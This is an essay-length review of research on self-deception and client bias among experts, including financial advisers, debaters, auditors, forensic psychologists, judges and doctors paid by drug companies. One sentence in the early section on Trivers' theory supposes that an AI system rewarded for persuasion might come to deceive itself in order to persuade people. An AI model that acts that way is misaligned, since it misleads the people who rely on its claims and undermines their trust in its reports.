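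The advisers kept recommending the lottery after the bonus stopped, and they chose it for themselves. Chen and Gesche explain this by advisers' wish to appear incorruptible. An adviser who drops the lottery once the bonus stops more or less admits why he recommended it, and even one who never believed his own advice may take a poor gamble to avoid that. If he mainly wants to look incorruptible to other people, his choice is weak evidence that he talked himself into liking the lottery, but if he wants to look incorruptible to himself, his motive is hard to tell apart from self-deception.

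Britain's Retail Distribution Review banned commissions on financial advice, but Chen and Gesche (2016) warn in *Removing Commissions Does not Restore Impartial Advice* that commissions might keep biasing advice after a ban. If they are right, a ban should work better on new advisers than on those who have spent years recommending products for a commission.

### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

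The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others, and he developed the idea with the psychologist William von Hippel in a 2011 article. Liars have to hide what they know, and may give themselves away by fidgeting or hesitating. Believing the false claim removes the need to hide anything. False beliefs generally lead to worse decisions, but if persuading people brings large benefits and they are reasonably good at spotting liars, a sincere false belief can help the speaker more than the truth would.

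This would explain why motivated error should be common among experts who earn their living by convincing people, and it might also apply to an AI system rewarded for doing the same. It makes two testable predictions: people who expect to persuade others should become more confident, and more confident people should be more persuasive.

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele gave 288 participants in Munich an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. Half then learned that they could later earn €15 in short face-to-face interviews by convincing other participants that they had scored in the top two of their group. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two.

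Participants who expected to persuade somebody put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. Exactly half of the participants were in the top two, so both groups were overconfident, but the prospect of persuading people seems to have increased overconfidence. This result is fragile on its own, because its p-value is 0.049 and it stops being significant without one participant who put his chance at 5%. But when the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 people, the averages were 60.8% and 54.4%, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

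The estimates were probably sincere. Nobody else would see them, and participants could win €3 under rules that made the truth their best answer. The secrecy is better evidence of sincerity than the prize, because a person who privately believed 58% and wrote 62% would have lost only about a quarter of a cent on average. In the repeat experiment, the researchers looked for other motives, such as reducing guilt about lying or wanting to look consistent to the experimenter, and found no evidence of them.

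To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers changed contestants' confidence without changing their ability. They showed each contestant a black or red ball to signal whether he was in the top two. The signal was correct three times in four, so some contestants got encouraging or discouraging news by luck. Each then told four "employers" his chance of being in the top two in a single sentence, and the employers, who were paid for accuracy, made their own estimates. Among contestants with the same actual result, those who had seen an encouraging ball received estimates 5.7 points higher than those who had seen a discouraging one. The researchers calculate that each extra point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about a third of a point. Around half of this effect came from the number contestants stated, and the rest presumably from how they said it.

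Both predictions held, but the benefit was small. Each extra point of confidence was worth a third of a point in an employer's estimate, so four extra points were worth a little over one. Contestants could also have stated a higher number without believing it. Among contestants with the same private confidence, each extra point claimed was associated with a rise of about 0.28 points in the employer's estimate. If the higher claim caused the rise, a contestant would have gained about as much by lying by five points as by deceiving himself by four.

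The theory works only if listeners can catch liars, but in laboratories people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Schwardmann and van der Weele reply that a spouse, a recruiter or a loan officer is harder to fool than a stranger in a laboratory, which is plausible. They also gave some employers a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, which should have made contestants' private confidence matter more. In those sessions, private confidence had no detectable effect. The researchers put little weight on this result because a fault in the randomization left very few of these contestants with misleading news, but this part of the theory still lacks direct support.

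Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), including von Hippel, also found that participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others. When participants could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that was likely to bring them good news, and the resulting confidence made them more persuasive. Kunda's theory predicts this kind of selective search, and here the motive was to persuade.

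### Debaters who argue the side they are given

Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where experienced debaters learn shortly before speaking which side of a motion they must argue. These debaters are more practised at persuasion than laboratory participants, who have little experience of it and may never have thought about how it affects their own beliefs. Debaters also have good reason to guard against this effect, because they know that the organisers assign their side at random.

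The debaters persuaded themselves before the debate started. They came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and became more confident in its position. In the 2019 version of *Self-Persuasion*, which covers two competitions where debaters were rewarded for reporting truthfully, they also became more willing to donate to causes that fitted their side. The donations matter because someone who only pretends to agree with a motion has little reason to donate.

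Random assignment rules out prior beliefs as the explanation, but the effect could still arise without a motive. Debaters who prepare one side spend their time thinking of arguments for it, and may forget that they have heard only half the case. However, the effect persisted after an hour's exchange of arguments, which should have removed most of it if this were the whole explanation. It also persisted when the payment for accurate answers was increased tenfold, which makes it harder to argue that debaters were giving their assigned side's view rather than their own.

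The effects were smaller than in the laboratory. Experience may slightly reduce the bias, or people may be less likely to change their minds about a real motion than about an artificial task. Like the law students in mock trials, the debaters weren't arguing for money. The study is good evidence that arguing for a conclusion can make people believe it, which supports the idea that paid advocates come to believe their clients, but it doesn't show what effect the pay adds.

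### What limits self-deception

Clear evidence limits how far people can deceive themselves. Even the contestants in Munich who hoped to impress employers had a rough sense of how they had done, since people with higher test scores gave themselves better chances. In the advice game, a single ball has a one-in-four or one-in-three chance of being misleading, so an adviser who would like to ignore it can easily do so.

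Forgetting has a subtler limit in Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's model, because a person who knows that he tends to forget bad news should be suspicious when he can't remember any news. Suppose the adviser with 20 cents' worth of guilt is shown 100 balls, half of which go against his commission. If he takes in 80 of them and suppresses every unwelcome one, he will have no memory of the ball in 60 cases, because he suppressed 40 and missed 20. The ball was unwelcome in 50 of those 60, or 83%. His guilt then comes to 16.7 cents, which is more than the commission, so he still turns it down. If he takes in only 40 balls, he will have no memory in 80 cases, of which 50, or 63%, were unwelcome. His guilt falls to 12.5 cents and he takes the commission. Distraction makes it easier for him to deceive himself because he can attribute a missing memory to inattention.

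The advisers who saw the ball first show that committing to a judgment before learning what it pays also helps. It works even on people who would have preferred not to do it. The judgment has to come before they know the commission, because showing people both facts together was no better than showing them the commission first. Letting advisers choose the order is also a poor safeguard, since the more selfish ones, as measured in a separate task, tended to ask for the commission first. Outside a laboratory, an adviser usually knows his commission rates before he meets the client, so somebody else would have to hide them from him or give the first assessment to a colleague who isn't paid on the result.

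The evidence that people deceive themselves less when being wrong costs them more money is surprisingly weak. Raising the payment for accuracy tenfold didn't remove the debaters' bias. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia raised the stakes for both adviser and client by a factor of 10 in one group and 100 in another. The effect of whether advisers learned of their commission before or after judging didn't change significantly, though with 275 and 110 advisers they could have missed a moderate change. Even with higher stakes, advisers in these games don't lose money for their own mistakes, because the client bears the loss and the adviser keeps the commission. A better test would look at experts who lose a lot of their own money if they are wrong.

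## Auditors and forensic psychologists hired by one side

Unlike the advisers in the commission games, auditors and forensic psychologists usually don't earn more for giving one particular answer. A company pays its auditor whether or not he approves its accounts, and a prosecutor pays a psychologist for the time she spends on a file. But the client prefers one answer and decides whom to hire next time, so these experts are in much the same position as the inspector of machine parts.

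US law requires publicly traded companies to pay outside auditors to examine their financial reports. The company proposes a way of accounting for something, and the auditor decides whether it complies with the profession's standard rules. Auditors rarely produce their own figures.

### Borderline accounts at a Big Four firm

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five accounting problems to 139 auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms. The auditors had five years' experience on average, and nine later withdrew their answers. Half of the auditors read that the company in question had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for a potential outside investor in the company.

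In one problem, a company paid $200 million for a football team that loses about $5 million a year, will probably never make money, and owes $12 million more than it owns. The company records $212 million of goodwill, an asset meant to represent what a business is worth beyond its net assets. The auditor has to say whether he accepts this and what he would report himself.

Auditors working for the company approved 29% of the accounts, and those working for the investor approved 21% (p = 0.037), a difference of less than half a problem out of five. The auditors' own valuations also favoured the company when it was their client, but the evidence is weaker. The paper gives a p-value of 0.081, although the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.046.

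The effect is small, but the manipulation was also weak. The client existed only in a sentence on a page, and nobody paid the auditors for an approval or asked them to defend one. The auditors also had reasons to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. Several worried that this would reflect badly on them.

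This is decent evidence that the client affects the verdict, but without a neutral group, it doesn't show which group's judgments shifted. Someone advising an investor also has good reason to be stricter than usual. Nor does it show whether the auditors were sincere, because they never gave a private answer to compare with their official one.

### Private valuations with a prize for accuracy

To study belief, the researchers recruited volunteers through newspaper advertisements and campus flyers. They divided 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. All four read the same packet about a company called E-Settle. The buyer and the seller each valued the company, and their agents either endorsed that value or suggested changes. Each agent also named the most the buyer should consider paying and the least the seller should consider accepting.

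Then each agent gave the experimenter a private valuation, with instructions to be as impartial as possible. A panel of eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and an agent who came within $3 million of their figure earned an extra $3. These are the agents' averages, in millions of dollars:

| | Buyer's agents | Seller's agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the buyer should consider paying (public) | 12.6 | 20.0 | 7.4 |
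| Least the seller should accept (public) | 9.4 | 16.2 | 6.8 |
| Own valuation (private) | 9.8 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The private gap was as wide as the public ones, although the agents no longer had anyone to please.

Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million by which the price favoured their client, and a third group received $3 plus up to $10 in "future business", with the amount chosen by the client. The pay scheme had no detectable effect on the bias in private valuations, and agents on the flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. So affiliation is enough to produce the bias, just as a role was enough among the students who argued mock cases. Money may still add to the bias, because there were only about nine agents in each combination of role and pay, and the experiment could easily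 have missed a moderate effect.

A further experiment with another 112 people paid every agent $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some spent a few minutes talking with them about home towns and hobbies. The private gap was $5.2 million, and getting acquainted had no detectable effect on it. Agents who never met their client were biased by $1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the rest, but a difference that size could be chance (p = 0.11).

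### Whether the agents believed their figures

Moore and colleagues conclude that the participants believed their biased assessments, because their private judgments matched their public ones. A participant who was lying would have had a reason to change his figure once the client could no longer see it. He stood to gain only $3 by changing it, but agents on a flat fee, at least, had nothing to gain by repeating the biased figure.

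The paper itself raises the alternative explanation that people wanted to look consistent with what they had just said in public. It replies that people often change their beliefs to match their public behaviour, as in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the dull task. If that happened here, the beliefs were sincere but came from the public report rather than from a biased reading of the packet. The experiment can't distinguish these two sources, because every agent knew his side before he read anything and reported publicly before privately.

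Another possible explanation is that the agents, who weren't experts, reasonably treated the client's valuation they had just seen as a second opinion. Their private figures did follow the clients' figures fairly closely (a correlation of 0.63), but the gap between the two sides remained after the researchers allowed for those figures.

The agents' answers about their own bias are harder to interpret. When asked how much their role had biased their private valuation, they gave an average of 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10, so they knew they were somewhat biased. Sellers' agents thought their role had raised their figure by about $0.9 million, and buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by about $0.1 million. Together these estimates explain only $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between the two sides, so the agents seem mostly not to have known how biased they were. But someone who is paid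 for accuracy and thinks his figure is $0.9 million too high should lower it before submitting it. Perhaps the agents hadn't considered their bias until they were asked, or perhaps some were indifferent to accuracy because $3 was too little to motivate them.

Agents could also bet on their private figure, which doubled the prize to $6 but required them to come within $1.5 million of the experts' figure instead of $3 million. In the experiment on acquaintance, 57% took the bet, and only 25% of all agents were that close. The bet doubles the prize for halving the range, so it is worth taking for anyone who thinks values near his figure are more likely than values further away, however unsure he is. The gap between the two percentages therefore needn't reflect overconfidence. The bet wouldn't be worth taking for someone who knew his figure was much too high or much too low, so the bets are mild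 evidence that many agents meant what they wrote.

The agents passed a test of belief, so they probably did believe most of what they reported. But they were volunteers who had been loyal to a stranger for only an afternoon. The professional auditors showed a bias, but they were not tested on whether they believed their own conclusions.

### Moral seduction

A real auditor works with a client for years. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call the effect "moral seduction", a gradual build-up of pressures to slant one's conclusions that most professionals don't notice.

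They identify three sources of pressure. Managers can usually replace the auditor who checks their accounts, and companies are more likely to switch auditors after a critical report. Auditors often go on to work for their clients. Accounting firms also sell clients other services, such as consulting. By 1999, these services brought the major firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits.

The pressures take effect gradually. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second year, the client goes slightly beyond what they allow. Objecting would raise the question of why he didn't object before, so he ignores it. In the third year, he endorses accounts that clearly break the rules, hoping that the client will fix the problem before the next audit. By the fourth year, he and the client are covering up what they have done.

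This auditor's first decision may be a motivated error, or even an honest one, since the practice really was borderline, but his last is a lie. He probably stops believing his own reports in the third year, when he approves the accounts to avoid admitting a mistake, because he can hardly do that without suspecting that he made one. An investigator who arrives in the fourth year will find a conspiracy and may wrongly conclude that there was one from the start.

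Evidence from scandals is therefore a poor guide to how sincere auditors usually are. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, held hearings on auditor independence in 2000, the commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove an auditor had knowingly slanted a report. The industry replied that nobody had shown that consulting work had tainted a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that an auditor who doesn't know he is biased won't write such a memo. They are right, but the lack of such memos doesn't support their theory either, since perfectly objective auditors wouldn't write them.

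Some of the scandals they cite suggest deliberate corruption. US regulators found that Arthur Andersen had conspired to hide accurate accounting data from the public while its client Waste Management overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion. Andersen also audited Enron, the energy company whose collapse brought Andersen down. The firm's most senior people overruled its internal standards group's recommendations about the Enron account, and at least some of them had heard the objections. The claim that deliberate corruption is the exception rests mainly on laboratory experiments like the ones with E-Settle.

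### Reputation and liability

Many economists see this differently. In the models that Moore and colleagues attribute to Rick Antle, Linda DeAngelo and Dan Simunic, an auditor's incentives determine whether he does a thorough audit or colludes with the managers. An accounting firm's approval is valuable only while investors trust it, and shareholders can sue a firm that approves false accounts. DeAngelo and Simunic argue that large firms should be especially good at resisting pressure. On this view, a firm has good reason to set up internal checks and deal with biased partners itself.

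The evidence from real audits doesn't settle the dispute. Several studies found that audits get worse as the relationship between auditor and client lengthens, which fits moral seduction. Some studies found that high consulting fees bias auditors, but other researchers dispute this. Studies of whether large firms resist pressure better are inconclusive, as are studies of forcing companies to change auditors regularly. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse.

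They reply to the economists that lawsuits are distant and uncertain, while losing a client is immediate. A large firm may not need any particular client, but the career of the partner in charge of the account often depends on keeping that client. Congress also weakened the threat of lawsuits in 1995 by making accounting firms liable only for their own share of the damage in most securities fraud cases. Before that, they could have had to pay for all of it.

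A more basic problem is that a penalty deters an auditor only to the extent that he thinks he might incur it. Suppose that approving some doubtful accounts would keep $2 million in fees, but would cost him $50 million if the accounts turned out to be false. If the true chance of this is 10%, the expected cost is $5 million and he should refuse. But if he has persuaded himself that the chance is 1%, he calculates an expected cost of $0.5 million and approves. A penalty of just over $20 million would deter an auditor who judged the risk correctly, but deterring this one would take more than $200 million. Penalties can still deter people who make motivated errors, but they have to be much larger.

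The economists' best answer is probably that the firm doesn't have to rely on the partner's judgment, because fear of lawsuits can lead it to appoint a second reviewer whose income doesn't depend on the client. Andersen's standards group was something like this, and it failed because the firm could overrule it. But that is one well-known failure, and the news doesn't report the cases where fear of lawsuits prevented a biased audit.

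Moore and colleagues would rather remove the pressures. They propose that auditors sell nothing but audits and take no jobs with clients, and that companies hire auditors for a fixed term and be unable to fire them during it. They also mention Joshua Ronen's scheme, in which companies would insure their financial reports and the insurers would choose the auditors. Because an insurer would have to pay if the accounts were false, it would have a financial reason to choose an accurate auditor.

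They also propose that auditors make their own assessment before they see the company's, on the theory that people find it easier to approve somebody else's self-serving figure than to come up with one. The later experiment with Big Four auditors gives this little support. Half of them worked out their own answer to each problem before judging the company's accounting, half did the reverse, and the order made no detectable difference.

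### Forensic psychologists with the same four files

American prosecutors and defence lawyers hire psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how likely a sex offender is to offend again. If the two sides' experts disagree, it may be because each lawyer looked for an expert whose views already favoured their side. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, designed an experiment that rules out this explanation.

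*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which researchers offered 118 experienced practitioners a two-day workshop on tests used in court cases in return for some paid consulting. Of these, 108 took part. The researchers led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence, but everyone scored the same four offenders, from genuine case records, on the same two tests.

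Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes the effect as dramatic, and as much larger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99R. On the PCL-R, the more subjective of the two instruments, the expert rates an offender's psychopathic traits. The Static-99R estimates the risk of reoffending from a short list of mostly factual items, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

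The PCL-R leaves much more to the expert's judgment. It has 20 items, such as lack of remorse, which the expert scores 0, 1 or 2. Suppose the file could support either of two neighbouring scores on five items. An expert who always chooses the higher score will finish five points above one who always chooses the lower, and a colleague could not call either expert's scores wrong. The Static-99R involves fewer such choices, because the file generally shows how many convictions a man has.

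This is about as good as evidence of causation gets in the literature on experts. The participants were practising professionals doing a familiar task, and neither they nor any lawyer had chosen their side. Although Big Think describes it as bias without money being explicitly involved, both groups were paid to consult. The fee therefore can't explain the difference between them, but an expert may still hope that a satisfied client will hire them again.

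The evidence of sincerity is weaker. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) attributes the result mainly to unconscious bias, but allows that some of the experts may have been trying to act as hired guns. Murrie told Pacific Standard, in *Bias in the Court*, that the public talks about hired guns but no expert thinks he is one. But the experts were producing scores for the side they thought had hired them, so a liar would have shown the same bias. The difference between the instruments isn't evidence of sincerity either, because a liar would also slant his scores most where it is hardest to catch. A better test would ask the same experts afterwards for their private estimates, with a prize for matching a neutral panel, as with E-Settle.

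### Selection, later studies and attempts to correct the bias

Lawyers and experts choose each other in real cases. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about capital cases. Those more strongly opposed to the death penalty were more willing to work for the defence and more likely to turn down capital cases altogether. The gap between opposing experts in court therefore probably reflects both selection and the allegiance that Murrie and colleagues found, so using the whole gap to measure the effect of being hired would overstate that effect.

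Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, summarise several field studies. Two Canadian studies compared PCL-R evaluations by experts for the prosecution, the defence and the court, and found a pattern like the American one. Chevalier and colleagues found that how experts report and interpret Static-99R scores varies with the side that usually hires them. A more objective instrument limits how much an expert can change the score, but the expert still has to interpret it for the court.

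Laboratory results have been less consistent. Sauerland and colleagues gave participants a letter from the defence or the prosecution and found that it biased their assessments of a witness's statement. Arbiyah and colleagues tried to produce the bias with similar letters and failed. Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 people with training in assessing witnesses, most of them students, to judge an allegation of child sexual abuse on behalf of the defence, the court, or the party that represents the alleged victim in German trials. The client had no significant effect on how credible they rated the allegation, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the alleged victim did.

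So the participants weighed the evidence in their client's favor without reaching a different conclusion. Perhaps selective weighing has to be fairly strong before it changes a verdict. The sample was also smaller than planned, so the researchers may have missed a modest effect on the ratings.

Correcting the bias has proved difficult. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants use a method devised for intelligence analysts. They listed every plausible hypothesis, checked each piece of evidence against all of them in a table, and preferred the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference. Sauerland and colleagues asked people to consider information on both sides, or gave them alternative scenarios, with no more success. These results are surprising, since imagining the opposite result removed the bias in the capital punishment experiment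 and listing weaknesses nearly did so in the accident suit. This may be partly because German courts have required experts to test alternative hypotheses since 1999, so Otzipka and Volbert's control group was already doing something similar. It may also matter that the students in the accident suit had to attack their own side's case, while an expert using a table of hypotheses can decide how much each piece of evidence counts.

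*Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* cites surveys in which forensic evaluators named willpower and introspection as remedies for bias. The evaluators also saw more bias in their colleagues than in themselves. Doctors who accept gifts from drug companies say much the same about their colleagues. Introspection is unlikely to help, because an expert who reviews her reasoning will find scores that she can defend one by one. To detect the bias, she needs to know how she would have scored the doubtful items if the other side had hired her, and she can't observe that.

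### Judges who set their politics aside

*"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) is the best evidence that professional training can protect people from motivated reasoning. Kahan and his colleagues asked 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public to rule as judges on two invented cases.

In one case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve, and the question was whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "debris". Half of the participants read that the defendants were helping people to cross the border illegally, and the other half that they were building a fence to keep such people out. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a centre that offered abortion services in one version and counselled women against abortion in the other. He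 knew that the information was confidential but not that leaking it was a crime, and the law punished only those who "knowingly" broke it. In both cases, the detail that varied was irrelevant to the legal question.

It mattered a great deal to the public. Among people who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the immigrant aid workers but only 41% against the fence builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%. Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much likelier a person was to find a violation when that verdict suited his values, averaged over the two cases:

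| | Effect of values on the verdict, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Public | 22 (±6) |
| Law students | 12 (±14) |
| Lawyers | 2 (±14) |
| Judges | −5 (±12) |

For judges and lawyers, the effect can't be distinguished from zero. The difference between judges and the public, 27 points, is far too large to be chance. The judges' estimate is still consistent with a bias of up to about seven points in the expected direction. The results are about 20 times more likely if judges have no bias than if they have a 10-point bias, but less than three times more likely than if they have a five-point bias. The approval rates of the Big Four auditors differed by eight points, and an effect of roughly that size would have been hard to detect here.

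The study provides good evidence that the judges weren't just unusually fair-minded people. Participants also rated how serious various risks were, including global warming and legal marijuana, and the judges divided along the same lines as everyone else. They relied on their values when assessing these risks, even though they had ignored them when reading a statute.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense". Training and practice teach lawyers to recognise types of case, so they notice the features that matter before their sympathies can distract them. Most judges and lawyers read each statute the same way, although the wording was ambiguous and the public split almost evenly in three of the four versions.

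### When expertise protects and when it supplies excuses

General reasoning ability does not seem to protect people from motivated reasoning. Kahan and colleagues cite research finding that members of the public who are better at careful, effortful reasoning are more divided by their values on subjects such as climate change and gun control. This fits Kunda's theory, since a better reasoner can justify more conclusions. The judges were protected by something narrower, which did not work on questions outside the law.

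The judges may have differed from the other experts because some professions have shared answers. In those professions, an expert who wants to reach a particular conclusion has to depart from what any colleague would say, and he will probably notice. When the rules don't settle a question, an expert can use his knowledge to find respectable reasons for either answer. The researchers chose the auditors' problems because the accounting rules gave no clear solution, and the forensic experts were more biased on the instrument that left more to their judgment. According to Otzipka and Volbert, a study of child abuse cases by McAuliff and Arter found allegiance mainly where the evidence was ambiguous.

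Kahan and colleagues rely on a theory of expert judgment by the political scientist Howard Margolis, in which experts learn to recognise patterns by reviewing their successes and failures. Forensic psychologists have less chance to learn shared answers this way. A psychologist whose high risk score helps to keep a man locked up never finds out whether he would have offended again. An auditor who approves false accounts may find out if the company collapses, but many companies with doubtful accounts survive. Judges also get little feedback from the results of their decisions, but higher courts and other lawyers tell them when they have misread a statute.

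The other explanation is that the judges had no client. Political sympathy gave them a reason to prefer one verdict, but neither side had chosen them or could decline to hire them again. In their account of moral seduction, Moore and colleagues cite accountability research which found that people who answer to an audience with known views tend to look for reasons to agree with it, while people who answer to a respected audience whose views they can't guess tend to become more self-critical. An auditor reporting to his client is in the first position, and a trial judge whose ruling may be appealed is closer to the second.

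Lawyers help compare the two explanations, because they resisted political bias about as well as the judges did, yet practising lawyers predict outcomes that favour their own clients. This suggests that legal training reduces political bias more than it reduces bias toward a client. The comparison is rough, since predicting who will win differs from interpreting a statute, and lawyers have some choice about whom they represent. A better test would give Kahan's two cases to retired judges, tell each judge that one of the parties had hired them as an arbitrator, and see whether the judges still agreed with each other.

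## Doctors and medical researchers who take industry money

Doctors usually earn nothing from prescribing a company's drug, but the company may buy them lunch, pay them to give a talk, or contract them to run a trial. Drug and device companies paid American medical professionals and teaching hospitals a record $14.67 billion in 2025, according to Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025* (2026). About $9.5 billion of this was for research and $3.92 billion was for general payments, which include meals and consulting fees.

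### Why a small gift might matter

In 2003 the psychologist Jason Dana and George Loewenstein, one of the economists behind the accident-suit experiments, argued that a gift can unconsciously bias how a doctor weighs evidence, even if she would never sell her judgment. Many professional guidelines treat gifts as possible bribes. They forbid expensive ones but allow pens and coffee, on the assumption that no doctor would sell her judgment for a pen. Limits on value don't remove the bias, because small gifts can produce it too. Good intentions don't remove it either, because a doctor can only correct a bias she notices. Dana later wrote, in an appendix to a National Academies report, that a biased person "will sincerely claim objectivity". *All Gifts Large and Small* (2003), by Katz, Caplan and Merz, also criticised value limits, for much the same reason.

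At the time, this was mostly an inference from research on people who weren't doctors. The inference later gained some support when E-Settle agents on a flat fee favoured clients who could do nothing more for them.

Doctors' opinions of one another also fit the theory. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors in internal medicine by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% said that contact with drug companies didn't influence their own prescribing, but only 16% thought other doctors were equally unaffected. As a group, either they were too cynical about their colleagues or many of them were wrong about themselves. The survey can't show which, or whether the denials were sincere, since it is embarrassing to admit to being influenced by a drug company, even on a questionnaire.

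### Reminding trainees of their sacrifices

Sah and Loewenstein, in *Because I'm Worth It* (2010), tested how doctors justify accepting gifts. They gave 301 American residents (qualified doctors still in training) a survey supposedly about quality of life and values. Ten questions asked how acceptable it was to take things from industry, ranging from sponsored courses to gifts for personal use.

A control group answered these questions first. A second group first answered questions about the sacrifices they had made for their training, such as lost sleep, low pay and debt. A third group answered the sacrifice questions and then said whether they agreed that stagnant salaries and rising debt justify accepting gifts.

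| | Control | Reminded of sacrifices | Reminded and offered the excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 60 | 120 | 121 |
| Average acceptability of gifts (1 to 5) | 2.86 | 3.13 | 3.44 |
| Share who found gifts acceptable | 22% | 48% | 60% |

Chance would rarely produce either increase in the average (p = 0.02 for the reminder and p = 0.001 for the excuse).

Just over half of the third group rejected the excuse, even though the researchers counted "neither agree nor disagree" as agreement. The excuse seems to have affected them anyway. Among residents who rejected it, those who had just read it found gifts more acceptable than those in the control group did. Residents who accepted it rated gifts highly in all three groups. The comparison is slightly imperfect because reading the excuse early also persuaded some residents, with 47% of the third group agreeing with it compared with 30% of the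 control group. But the residents it persuaded were probably those who already liked gifts more, and losing them should have lowered the average rating among those who still rejected it.

The experiment kept the temptation the same and varied only the justification. Supplying a justification was enough to change the residents' answers, as Kunda's theory predicts. But a resident who decides that she deserves a free dinner hasn't formed a false belief about any drug. Also, nobody offered the residents real gifts, so the study doesn't show how many more they would have accepted.

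### Meals, payments and prescriptions

A federal database called Open Payments lists what companies give to American doctors. Researchers can match it with the drugs those doctors prescribe under Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing* (2016) matched the two for four promoted drugs. Doctors who had received a single meal from a drug's maker, worth less than $20 on average, had higher odds of choosing that drug over its rivals. The odds were 1.18 times as high for a cholesterol drug and 2.18 times as high for an antidepressant.

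Doctors who received more industry-sponsored meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed the promoted drugs more often, but 2 Minute Medicine's *Pharmaceutical industry sponsored meals linked to increased prescribing of promoted medications* notes that the absolute increase was small. If a drug makes up 1% of prescriptions in its class, doubling the odds raises its share to only about 2%.

Ahmed Sayed and colleagues found a similar pattern among 7,401 neurologists who prescribed multiple sclerosis drugs between 2015 and 2019. According to HealthDay's *Industry Payments Common Among Neurologists Prescribing MS Drugs* (2025), 78.5% of them received industry payments, totaling $163.6 million. The median amount was $779, but the top tenth of recipients got over 95% of the money, or roughly $270,000 each. *Pharma Payments Might Influence MS Drug Prescriptions, Researchers Argue* (2025) reports that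 neurologists who received payments were more likely to prescribe the paying company's drugs, especially if the payments were large, sustained and recent. But neurologists who prescribed a lot of these drugs were also more likely to receive payments.

If companies pay doctors who already favour their drugs, paid doctors will prescribe those drugs more often even if the money changes nobody's mind. Suppose that 200 doctors out of 1,000 choose a company's drug for 40% of their patients, and the other 800 choose it for 10%. The company pays 150 of the first group to give talks and buys lunch for 150 of the second, and no doctor's prescribing changes. The paid doctors will use the drug for 25% of their patients on average, and the unpaid ones for about 12%. A researcher who sees only these averages might conclude that the money had doubled prescribing.

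Doctors who receive larger payments prescribe more of the company's drug, but this doesn't show that the payments influence them, because the company may spend the most on its keenest supporters. The link between recent payments and prescribing fits influence slightly better, but a company might also start paying a doctor when it notices that he has started prescribing its drug. The American Medical Association is therefore right that payments don't necessarily imply undue influence.

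Changes in the rules give better evidence, because researchers can compare prescribing before and after a change that individual doctors didn't choose. Ian Larkin, Loewenstein and colleagues studied 19 academic medical centres that had restricted contact between doctors and drug salespeople (Slate, *Why Do Drug Reps Give Doctors Free Pens?*, 2017). After the restrictions, doctors there prescribed promoted drugs somewhat less than comparable doctors elsewhere. A company's choice of whom to pay can't easily explain that difference, although a centre may be trying to cut drug spending in other ways when it tightens its rules.

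A 2026 systematic review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, had similar results. Its ten studies contained 38 comparisons of doctors with more and less exposure to payments or marketing, and all of them leaned towards more prescribing among the more exposed. Six other comparisons, of restrictions on marketing, leaned towards less prescribing. The reductions were statistically significant mainly where the restrictions were comprehensive. The six comparisons of restrictions are more informative about cause because most of the 38 have the selection problem.

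Even these studies don't show that the gift itself matters. A salesperson who brings lunch also argues for the company's product, and a rule that bars salespeople from the building stops both the lunch and the argument. A doctor who hears only the salesperson's side of the evidence may be making an honest error, if she would have believed the same talk without the lunch. The company's money would then have influenced her without any motivated reasoning on her part.

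Researchers can look for the effect of gratitude by studying doctors who receive money from several competing companies. *How often do oncologists receive industry payments from competing companies?* (2026) found that a substantial minority of cancer doctors take money from every competing manufacturer in a class of drugs they commonly prescribe. If each payment only made a doctor favour that company's product, the effects should roughly cancel out. The study nevertheless found some evidence that doctors with balanced payments prescribe differently. Perhaps payments make doctors keener on the whole class of drugs, or every company courts the same busy doctors.

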